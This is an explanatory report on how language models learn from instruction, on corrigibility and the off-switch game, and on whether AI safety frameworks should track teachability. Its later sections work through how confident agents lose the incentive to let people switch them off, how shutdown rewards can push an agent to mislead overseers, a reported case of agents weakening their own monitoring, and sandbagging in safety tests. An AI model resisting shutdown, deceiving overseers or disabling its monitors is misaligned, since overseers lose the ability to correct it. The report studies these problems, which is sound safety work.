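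But memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested random rewards on newly generated word problems, using versions of the OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its original training. An early version gained almost nothing even when correct answers earned the reward. A later one started at 2.5% accuracy and gained 79.5 points on average from rewards for correct answers, but only 4.3 from random rewards. A version saved shortly after the developers switched to more carefully chosen training data started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points from random rewards.

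Random rewards had inconsistent effects. Four of the eight runs with that last version produced nearly all of its gain, and only three of twelve versions from the same stage gained more than 10 points on average.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that stronger models write fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers and random rewards. The later version still gained more, so the quality of the answers was not the only cause.

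They also replaced the questions with random text. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Picking the best run exaggerates the typical gain, but neither the questions nor the rewards could have taught the model any mathematics.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) that a single word can bring out part of a skill. Training a Qwen model by rewarding correct answers raised its score on AIME competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the trained model consistently began its replies with "Alright". Forcing the model to begin with that word without this training raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training.

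The researchers then used the trained model to choose the next piece of text only where the two models' predictions differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90% of the gain. A few choices can require a lot of skill, so this isn't necessarily further evidence that the training added little. For example, a chess master who picked one move in 25 for a beginner could win games the beginner would have lost.

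### New facts in the prompt and in the weights

The best evidence for real learning comes from made-up material. For example, the models that Dou and colleagues tested on invented laws and product manuals solved almost none of the tasks without the documents. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared putting made-up facts in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with fine-tuning the model on them. In both cases, the model was tested on conclusions that followed from the facts.

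One set of facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. During fine-tuning, her name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. The model was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it preferred names that had come after a description in its training. With neither, it did about as well as guessing.

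The difference arises from how the model uses the text. When the sentence about Barrington is in the prompt, the model can match a question about the director to the description and find the name beside it. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the weights so that the description becomes more likely after the name, which need not make the name more likely after the description.

A prompt also works like a change to the model's weights that lasts only while the prompt is in the context. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a standard building block of language models, processing a question with a lesson in the context gives the same result as processing the question alone with slightly different weights. That change depends on the model's actual weights, so what a model can learn from a prompt depends on its training.

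The prompt's advantage was smaller in other tests. With nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model was only somewhat better at reversing the comparison when the statements were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. After fine-tuning on a larger set of connected facts about invented categories, the model did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer. The prompt still had a clear advantage for conclusions that combined two facts, but it barely helped with categories about which the model had only one fact.

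Lampinen and colleagues largely fixed the weakness of fine-tuning. They had a model read the facts in its prompt and write out what followed from them, then added these conclusions to the training data. In many tests, fine-tuning then worked at least as well as putting the facts in the prompt. They studied only one model, which is now old, so the size of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting may differ in newer models.

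These experiments involve both kinds of gain. The model had to get the name Daphne Barrington from the lesson, but it could already infer from "X is the director" that the director is X.

### What people bring to a lesson

Schooling prepares people for a lesson much as training prepares a model. In Nam and McClelland's Sudoku study, 40 people had taken neither algebra nor geometry, and none of them became solvers, although this does not prove that the lack of those courses was the cause.

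Some short lessons seem mostly to bring out skills people already have. An explanation of the bat-and-ball problem, for example, probably gets people to use arithmetic they already know. Lessons on the harder rules of matrix puzzles are more likely to add something new, since many people don't find those rules by themselves. What they add may be narrow, which is also what psychometricians suspect of the gains when coaching raises test scores.

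People also respond to cues. Lampinen points out that they tend to reuse sentence structures they have recently heard or read. Practice in a language experiment could therefore improve their answers without teaching them any grammar.

However, learning a skill quickly does not prove that it was already there. Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2025) note in *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* that people learn academic tasks from tens of examples. In their simulations of students using tutoring software, a program that combined three ways of learning rules needed about as few examples as people do, while reinforcement learning needed far more. A person may therefore learn a new rule quickly because they have good methods for finding it, without already knowing it.

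### Is the difference only one of degree?

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition. A model that learns to label positive reviews "1" may be matching the examples to an idea of positivity it already has. However, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that recognition and learning rely on partly different attention heads, the components that relate parts of the text to one another. This suggests they are at least partly separate processes.

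A sharper test is whether the lesson supplies information that the question lacks. In information theory, H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains about an answer Y once the question X is known, ignoring how hard the answer is to work out. The question "What is 17 × 24?" fully determines the answer, 408, so H(Y | X) = 0. Mao and colleagues use this to explain how a model can improve at mathematics without receiving new information, by making better use of what is in the question. If the answer instead depends on an invented rule, and two answers are equally likely, H(Y | X) is 1 bit before the lesson. A lesson that states the rule reduces it to 0, which encouragement alone cannot do.

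That test is too strict for skills. A child who learns long multiplication has gained a skill, even though every answer was implied by the question. A skill is "already there" only relative to how much help it takes to bring it out. Mao and colleagues call this reachability, the best average score a model can attain with a given kind and amount of training. Two versions of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% on the word problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. The second was much closer to having the skill, which a single test could not show.

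The difference between adding a skill and bringing out one already there is a matter of degree, with a one-word cue and months of schooling far apart on the same scale. Information is different, because a lesson either contains a fact the learner lacks or does not.

### Four checks

An experimenter who finds that a lesson raises scores can investigate the gain in four steps, using separate groups of learners or fresh conversations with a model:

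1. **Teach a false rule.** Give some learners a lesson of the same length that consistently teaches a wrong rule, and count how many answers follow it. Random errors are a weaker test because they do not add up to another rule.
2. **Teach an invented rule.** Check that untaught learners do no better than chance, then see whether the lesson helps.
3. **Change the problems.** Test near-copies of the examples, different-looking problems that use the same rule, and problems to which the rule does not apply.
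4. **Wait, then give a reminder.** Test people again some weeks later. For a model, remove the lesson from the context. Then give a reminder that does not state the rule, such as "look for a pattern in the rows", to both taught and untaught learners.

A model will lose its gain when the lesson leaves its context, whether or not it learned anything new. The reminder is a better test of whether the lesson added a skill. If the reminder also helps a model that has not seen the lesson, the skill was already in the weights.

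| False rule | Invented rule | Changed problems | Reminder after a delay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores barely fall | No gain | Gain even where the rule does not apply | Helps untaught learners too | The lesson brought out an existing skill |
| Answers follow it | Gain | Gain wherever the rule applies | Helps only people who had the lesson | The learner acquired the rule |
| Answers follow it | Gain | Gain only on near-copies | Helps little | The learner copied or memorised the examples |
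| Scores barely fall | Gain | Gain wherever the rule applies | Helps untaught learners too | The learner can acquire new rules but already knew this one |

The last pattern shows why testing a false rule is not enough by itself. A learner may reject the false rule because it already knows the right answer, yet still be able to learn a rule it has never seen. Wang and colleagues' results cover two of the checks, and on both, one-example training resembles the first pattern. Training on a false answer still raised the model's score, and training on one problem improved its results across several areas of mathematics. They did not test an invented rule, so their experiment does not show how much new material the same model could learn.

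## Does a model that learns easily also accept correction?

A model that learns quickly can make good use of a correction, but it may still resist correction, or accept a false correction as readily as a true one. In the best-known mathematical treatment of the problem, teaching an AI agent more about what people want can remove its reason to let them stop it.

### What accepting correction involves

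Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for an AI system that tolerates or assists outside correction. They list four minimum requirements:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
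4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

A system can understand what its programmers want and still fail all four. Suppose they want an agent to run a warehouse safely but mistakenly give it the goal of shipping as many parcels as possible. If they later change the goal, fewer parcels will ship, so the change is bad by the agent's current goal. Explaining their real intention does not help, because the agent's goal is to ship parcels, not to do what they intended.

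Teachability is about learning, while corrigibility is about how a system treats the people who correct it. A correction can fix an answer or change the system itself, and accepting either kind involves several separate abilities and dispositions. Suppose an AI agent that keeps a shop's accounts has been adding refunds to income, and the owner tells it to subtract them.

| What the agent needs | In the example | A possible test |
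|---|---|---|
| Ability to use a correction | It can work out the total with refunds subtracted | Ask for the total under the new rule as a hypothetical |
| Willingness to use it | It redoes the accounts although this makes them late | Give a correction that conflicts with another goal |
| Judgement | It rejects a customer's claim that refunds are income | Mix true and false corrections |
| Retention | It still subtracts refunds next month | Give new cases in a fresh conversation |

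Most experiments record only the revised answer, so they don't separate ability from willingness. When the models in *Feedback Friction* kept choosing options that earlier feedback had shown to be wrong, they may have failed to understand the feedback or failed to act on it. The hypothetical question helps to show which. If an agent gives the right total when told to suppose that refunds are subtracted, but leaves the accounts unchanged, it has the ability to make the correction and fails to do so for some other reason.

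A model keeps a correction only if the harness saves it as a note or developers fine-tune the model on it. The fourth requirement on Soares and colleagues' list is harder to meet. If the accounting agent hands the refunds to a second agent, it has to pass on the owner's correction and make sure the owner can correct the second agent too.

### How teachability can help an overseer

People who supervise an AI agent usually discover its mistakes one at a time, after it has started work. If the agent learns well from a sentence of instruction, the supervisor can correct each mistake as soon as it appears. If it learns less well, the developer may have to collect examples and fine-tune the model, and the agent will repeat the mistake in the meantime.

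Brief instruction also lets people set rules for situations that nobody foresaw during training. For example, the shop owner can explain a new tax rule on the day it takes effect. An agent trained to ask for such information, as Cook and colleagues' models were, gives its supervisor a chance to prevent a mistake.

Accepting correction should make a system easier to teach. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper on designing goals that accept updates, starts from the observation that an agent learns the intended goal better if it does not resist training. But an agent that has learned the goal only partly can have a reason to resist further changes to it, so one that learns quickly at first may still resist correction later.

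The case for teachability depends on the right person doing the teaching, because a teachable agent is easier for anyone to teach, including people who are mistaken or malicious. An agent that learns a new rule from its owner in one sentence may learn a harmful one just as quickly from a customer's email or a web page.

### The off-switch game

The main theoretical difficulty comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person but which is uncertain what that is. For any proposed action, the robot has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the person, describe the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

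If the person never makes mistakes, the robot never does worse by asking, because the person will stop the action only if it is harmful, and stopping it then also serves the robot's goal. As long as the robot is unsure whether the action is good or harmful, asking is strictly better than its other options. This would not be true if the switch went off at random, because a random shutdown gives no information about whether the action is good.

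Real people do make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If the robot thinks both outcomes are equally likely, acting is worth 0 on average. The value of asking has two parts:

- Half the time the action is good, and the person allows it 90% of the time: 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5.
- Half the time the action is bad, and the person allows it by mistake 10% of the time: 0.5 × 0.1 × (−10) = −0.5.

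Asking is therefore worth 4, so the robot asks. Now suppose people teach it about their preferences until it is 95% sure the action is good. Asking is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 8.5, while acting without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so the robot stops asking.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of asking | Value of acting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
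| 50% | 4 | 0 | Ask |
| 80% | 7 | 6 | Ask |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9 | Act |

With these payoffs, if *p* is the robot's confidence and *e* is the person's error rate, asking is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). The two are equal when *p* = 1 − *e*, so the robot stops asking once its confidence exceeds the person's accuracy, which is 90% here.

The reason is that above this point the person's objection would no longer change the robot's decision. A robot that is 95% sure an action is good expects the person to object mistakenly to a good action 9.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.1) and correctly to a bad one 4.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.9). After hearing an objection, it would therefore still be 68% sure that the action was good.

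The lesson made the robot more useful, raising the value of its best option from 4 to 9, but it also removed the robot's incentive to leave the person in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same problem as a balance, in which a robot that is too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let that person switch it off.

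### Is it a problem if the robot stops asking?

One reply is that a well-informed robot is sometimes right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has the information it needs to act correctly, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. The person in the worked example is also better off if the robot acts without asking, provided its 95% confidence is accurate.

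The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it is 95% sure about actions of this kind, but only 80% of them are good. It will act without asking because it expects to gain 0.5 each time compared with asking. But acting is worth 6 on average and asking is worth 7, so it loses an average of 1 each time. People most need an off switch when a system is confidently wrong, but its confidence gives it little reason to let them use it.

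Designers could make the robot less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is easier to switch off but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. They recommend making the robot's uncertainty as accurate as possible. For teaching, this means checking that a lesson has not raised a learner's confidence more than its accuracy.

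The threshold also depends on how bad a bad action would be. If a bad action has a value of −100 instead of −10, the robot in the example keeps asking until it is almost 99% sure. At 95%, asking is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 8.05, and acting is worth only 4.5. Such an agent would still defer on the decisions that matter most, but only if it recognised how bad the worst outcome could be.

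In this model, teaching the robot gives it less reason to defer, but teaching the person gives it more, because a more accurate overseer raises the confidence at which the robot stops asking. If the person's error rate falls from 10% to 3%, asking is worth 9.2 to a robot that is 95% sure, so it starts asking again.

### Why uncertainty may not be enough

Soares and colleagues had argued a year earlier that an agent does not become corrigible just because it is uncertain about its goal. Suppose its goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and the programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent might study satisfaction by investigating which drugs produce the most of it. It would learn from what it observed, but it would probably still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

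That agent easily learns what satisfies people but does not accept correction about whether satisfying them was the right goal. Teaching it more about what satisfies people cannot fix this. The off-switch game avoids the problem by assuming that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, whatever that turns out to be. The hard part in practice is building a system with that goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only by waiting for the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult those sources, and decide for itself whether to act. The better it learns from documents or from watching people, the stronger its incentive to do this.

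Other researchers have tried to make an agent accept shutdown regardless of what it believes about its task. One approach, examined by Soares and colleagues, is to reward the agent for completing its task if nobody presses a shutdown button and for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the size of the reward for shutting down.

Suppose completing the task is worth 10 to an agent, and it expects a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. By misleading people it can cut this chance to 10%, but its work will be worth only 9. If shutting down is worth 2, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and misleading people is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent misleads them. If shutting down is worth 30, the agent has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If shutting down is worth 10, the agent gains nothing from either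 kind of manipulation.

An agent with rewards balanced like this is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to block it. But it also has no reason to repair the button, and repair is the third requirement for corrigibility. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their conditions. They also rejected a penalty for deception, because it would give the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty did not cover.

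*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. A "non-Archimedean" utility can rank one thing above any amount of another. If obeying the shutdown command ranks above the task in this way, an agent that becomes surer an action is worth +10 still has no reason to ignore the command.

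*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, without making the agent perform worse. The agent chooses actions by predicting the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without giving up any reward. It gains nothing by actually trying to prevent them, because its predictions already assume it has. Updates have to come through designated channels, so a stranger's message would not count as one.

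All these proposals are about agents with an explicit goal or reward. A large language model learns its behaviour from text and many kinds of further training, and nobody has written down what it maximises. The off-switch game can therefore help designers identify incentives to avoid creating, but they can't use it to predict whether a particular model will accept correction.

### True and false corrections

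The calculation that is worrying for an off switch is sensible for questions of fact, where a good learner has to resist some corrections. If a model is 95% sure of an answer and a person who is right 90% of the time disagrees, the model should usually keep its answer.

Recent experiments have found models both abandoning right answers and leaving errors unfixed. The chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* dropped 22 to 32% of its right answers when wrongly corrected. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash left 4.4% of planted errors unfixed even with feedback, and Qwen3-8B left 19.2%. The models and tasks were too different to say which mistake is more common.

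Dropping right answers at that rate can cancel out the benefit of feedback. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user disputes all of them. At the chemistry model's rate, it would lose 18 to 26 right answers. Even if it fixed all 20 of its wrong answers, its final score would be between 74 and 82.

The best balance depends on how reliable the person is. The table compares two imaginary models. The last two columns show each model's net gain in right answers after 100 corrections, subtracting one for each false correction it accepts.

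| Model | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Net gain if 90 are true | Net gain if 40 are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 95% | 60% | 79.5 | 2 |
| Cautious | 70% | 10% | 62 | 22 |

A model that readily accepts correction does better than a resistant one when the teacher is an expert, and much worse when the teacher is unreliable. A model that accepted every correction would do very well in experiments like *Feedback Friction*, where models get feedback only after wrong answers. To measure judgement, experimenters also have to dispute some right answers, and report separately how often the model accepts correction when it was right and when it was wrong.

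A correction is easier to judge when it comes with a reason. If the shop owner quotes the accounting rule, the agent can check whether the owner has quoted it accurately. If a customer only repeats that the agent is wrong, the repetition adds little information. A model that changes its answer because of repetition is responding to pressure, and the experimenter can't distinguish this from learning without including false corrections.

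### Disagreeing without resisting

A model should keep a well-supported answer when someone objects, but similar reasoning is dangerous when it leads the model to keep running after its developer tries to stop it. Developers can try to get the first behaviour without the second by training a model to use its own judgement about facts but to leave people in control of whether it runs and how they retrain it. The model can then maintain that its answer is right without resisting being switched off.

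Anthropic takes roughly this approach in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training them. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct its values and behaviour during the current period of AI development, and generally to put this ahead of its other ethical values. Anthropic's reason is that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, so people need to be able to step in even when the model is convinced it is right.

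Under the constitution, the model should accept oversight without first working out whether the overseer is likely to be mistaken. This is close to a reply to the off-switch game. A robot that stops asking at 95% confidence relies on that confidence being accurate, and a flaw in its training could make it inaccurate.

Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 that it does not equate corrigibility with obedience. He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse it, even one from Anthropic, but it must not interfere with its own training, try to copy itself elsewhere, or resist a legitimate decision to shut it down. Carlsmith compares this to conscientious objection.

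He also points out that refusal is a form of power. If AI systems come to do most of the work in an economy, they could shut down an institution by declining to work for it. Because the constitution refers to legitimate decisions, the model still has to judge whether a command comes from someone entitled to give it, just as it has to judge whether a factual correction is true.

Unlike the emergency stop, this priority is not absolute. Carlsmith says that Claude should weigh its priorities together, giving more weight to the higher ones, and that only a short list of prohibitions has no exceptions. This lets Claude use good sense in cases nobody anticipated, but makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends, and that methods that work now could fail with more capable models. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access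 models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it.

Models can also weaken oversight without apparently trying to resist it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Reading an instruction too broadly is a failure of judgement that better scores on following instructions would not necessarily reveal.

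Training that improves one part of accepting correction may make another part worse, because training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly. For example, when Klissarov and colleagues trained a model on mathematics feedback, it became better at mazes but slightly worse at editing code. Training a model to accept more true corrections could similarly make it accept more false ones. Developers therefore need to retest all four parts after such training, along with behaviour that seems unrelated.

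### Teaching the people who oversee a stronger system

Overseers can learn too, and in the off-switch game, the robot has more reason to ask an overseer who is more accurate. Learning to be more accurate becomes difficult when the system is better at the task than any person. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play far better than they do.

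To find something to teach, the researchers first compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had evaluated, and looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished them. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, then looked for other positions where the same pattern explained AlphaZero's choice.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. The student had to choose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions that used the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved faster than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts they illustrate, this brief training brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's normal training.

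This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and a check for concepts that were already common in human games eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. Many of the rejected patterns were already familiar or applied to just one position, so the share that remained is not the share of what AlphaZero has learned that people could learn too.

Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former holders of a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases:

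1. They solved puzzles without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred moves.
3. They solved new puzzles that used the same concepts.

The second phase was teaching by demonstration. The grandmasters received no explanations and no labels showing which puzzles belonged together. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This slow plan was the only one that kept its advantage.

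The table shows how many puzzles each grandmaster solved, with gains calculated from these counts. (The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, but the counts imply 9.)

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Raw gain, in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 | 0.15 |
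| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 | 0.29 |

All four people improved. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The true standard error must be at least 0.3, given how much the results vary between concepts. The average gain would still be well above zero, but four people are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

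The study also had no comparison group for the grandmasters, though the researchers did train the program that acted as a student on random positions for comparison. Seeing a series of surprising moves may have taught the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. They could have tested it by showing some of the grandmasters equally surprising moves from unrelated positions.

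An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes cases where grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. They had found the right idea but misjudged its value. An overseer could similarly recognize that a system's plan is possible but wrongly conclude that it is bad.

The study is encouraging about whether people can learn from a stronger system, but it provides less evidence about whether they can check one. The grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's moves themselves, and they missed more than half even after the lesson. An overseer usually sees the system's proposal and has to accept or reject it. That may be easier, because the proposal directs attention to the right part of the problem, or harder, because a confident proposal from a stronger system is difficult to dismiss.

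The scoring is a more serious problem, because a grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games, but learning to agree with a system is different from learning to catch its mistakes. If a system is right 95% of the time, someone who approves everything it proposes will also be right 95% of the time, but will never stop a bad action. In the off-switch example, asking this person would be worth 9, the same as not asking.

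A test of overseers should therefore include wrong proposals, and count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. Researchers could take a strong chess program's moves, replace some with plausible mistakes, and ask players to accept or reject each one before and after a lesson. A second group could practise for the same time without the lesson. If the taught group accepted more moves, it would have become better at overseeing the program only if it also rejected more of the mistakes; otherwise it would just have learned to trust the program.

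The most useful knowledge may also be the hardest for overseers to learn. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early stages of processing represented human ideas, such as control of the centre of the board, with up to 85% accuracy. In the later stages, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. An explanation in familiar terms might therefore leave out much of what determines the program's move.

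Demonstrations avoid some of this difficulty because nobody has to put the idea into words. One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues struggled to describe. But an overseer who has learned only from demonstrations may be unable to explain an objection to a colleague or give the system a reason it can check.

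## Should teachability be tracked as a capability of AI models?

Teachability does not meet OpenAI's published criteria for a tracked capability, mainly because learning quickly is not dangerous by itself. Developers still have a good reason to measure it, because a test of a dangerous ability can make a model look safer than it is if the testers leave out instructions that users later supply.

### What tracking commits a developer to

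Several of the largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities could make a model dangerous and what the developer will do when a model acquires them. A developer that tracks a capability commits to measuring it regularly and to taking specific actions when it reaches set levels.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each has two levels. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk, so OpenAI has to add safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development too.

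The consequences can include paused research and extra computing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring every use of Astra with software tools and kept much of its research with the model paused until the work met stricter security rules. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it checks. It released GPT-6 Astra in September with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first at the Critical level.

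OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. Version 2, from April 2025, is still the latest.

### Teachability against OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. By "severe harm", OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

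| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does teachability meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path from the ability to severe harm | Only together with another ability |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Only within a dangerous field |
| Severe | A plausible threat that would cause severe harm | Not by itself |
| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of 2021 | Possibly |
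| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot undo | Not by itself |

Suppose a model cannot break into well-protected computers until it reads a 20-page manual. This could plausibly lead to severe harm, but the harm would come from hacking, which OpenAI already tracks. The model might also use its ability to learn from instructions for something harmless, such as learning a new tax rule from a single page.

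Researchers can measure how much a model improves after a lesson, but its average gain on harmless tasks may not predict its gain on a particular dangerous one. The human-written skills in SkillsBench, for example, improved performance on average but lowered it on some tasks.

Of OpenAI's criteria, teachability comes closest to meeting "net new", which covers outcomes that nobody could previously have achieved at the same scale or cost. People have long learned from manuals, but one person can now put the same lesson into the prompts of thousands of AI agents at little cost, so a threat based on mass teaching could qualify.

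A developer can usually remove a lesson by ending the conversation and deleting any saved notes, but this would not undo harm the model had already done using the lesson, such as a cyberattack.

Teachability fits better among what OpenAI calls Research Categories, abilities it studies but does not track. It studies some because it needs to understand the threat better, and others because progress in them could weaken its safeguards. One is sandbagging, when a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. A teachable model can create a similar gap without hiding its ability, because the testers may not have given it the right instructions.

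### What other frameworks include

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the risks from AI research and from models with the wrong goals. Google's assessments of these risks also draw on general abilities such as agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. Learning is not among the examples listed, though Google's testers could still take it into account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

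According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally set capability levels with required safeguards and committed to pause development if the safeguards were not ready in time. It substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The main parts of the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), include recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with rules for external review. A risk report could describe how much a model's dangerous abilities change with instruction, without requiring a threshold for teachability.

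### Why an untaught test can mislead

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can complete half the tasks on a test of some dangerous skill. The model completes 34%, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. A user then gives the model a document they wrote explaining the usual procedure, and it completes 50.5%. The weights have not changed, and the developer's original measurement was accurate. SkillsBench found a gain of about this size, although on ordinary professional tasks.

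Google tries to reduce this problem by testing models with suitable software, computing time and other aids. It acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. But its rules for repeating a full assessment mostly concern new versions of a model, and a newly published document can improve an old version. Google also monitors models after release, which could reveal such an improvement once people are using it.

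Developers cannot test every lesson that someone might write, but measuring teachability on harmless tasks would help them decide how large a safety margin to leave. If a page of instructions often adds 10 to 20 points, a model that scores 5 points below a dangerous level could reach it with instruction. Google already sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to allow for progress between assessments, and it could allow for teaching in the same way. The margin would be only a rough estimate because gains vary so much between tasks.

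Training can also change teachability quickly. Klissarov and colleagues' feedback training made Gemini 2.5 Flash much better at solving language puzzles with a teacher's help. A developer that tests models only without a teacher could miss part of such an improvement, though it would probably notice some of it, because the training also raised the model's scores without a teacher.

### Learning on the job and economic forecasts

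Teachability also affects how useful a model is at work. Suppose one model does 60% of an office's tasks correctly and never improves, while another starts at 50% and reaches 80% after a manager spends an hour writing instructions. The first model would score higher in a test on the day of release, but the second would be more useful for the rest of the year.

Learning on the job was central to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match the full range of people's mental abilities.) He argued that employees are valuable largely because they build up knowledge of a job and learn from their mistakes, and that language models would affect the economy more slowly because they can't do this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November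 2025 that models generalise much less well than people.

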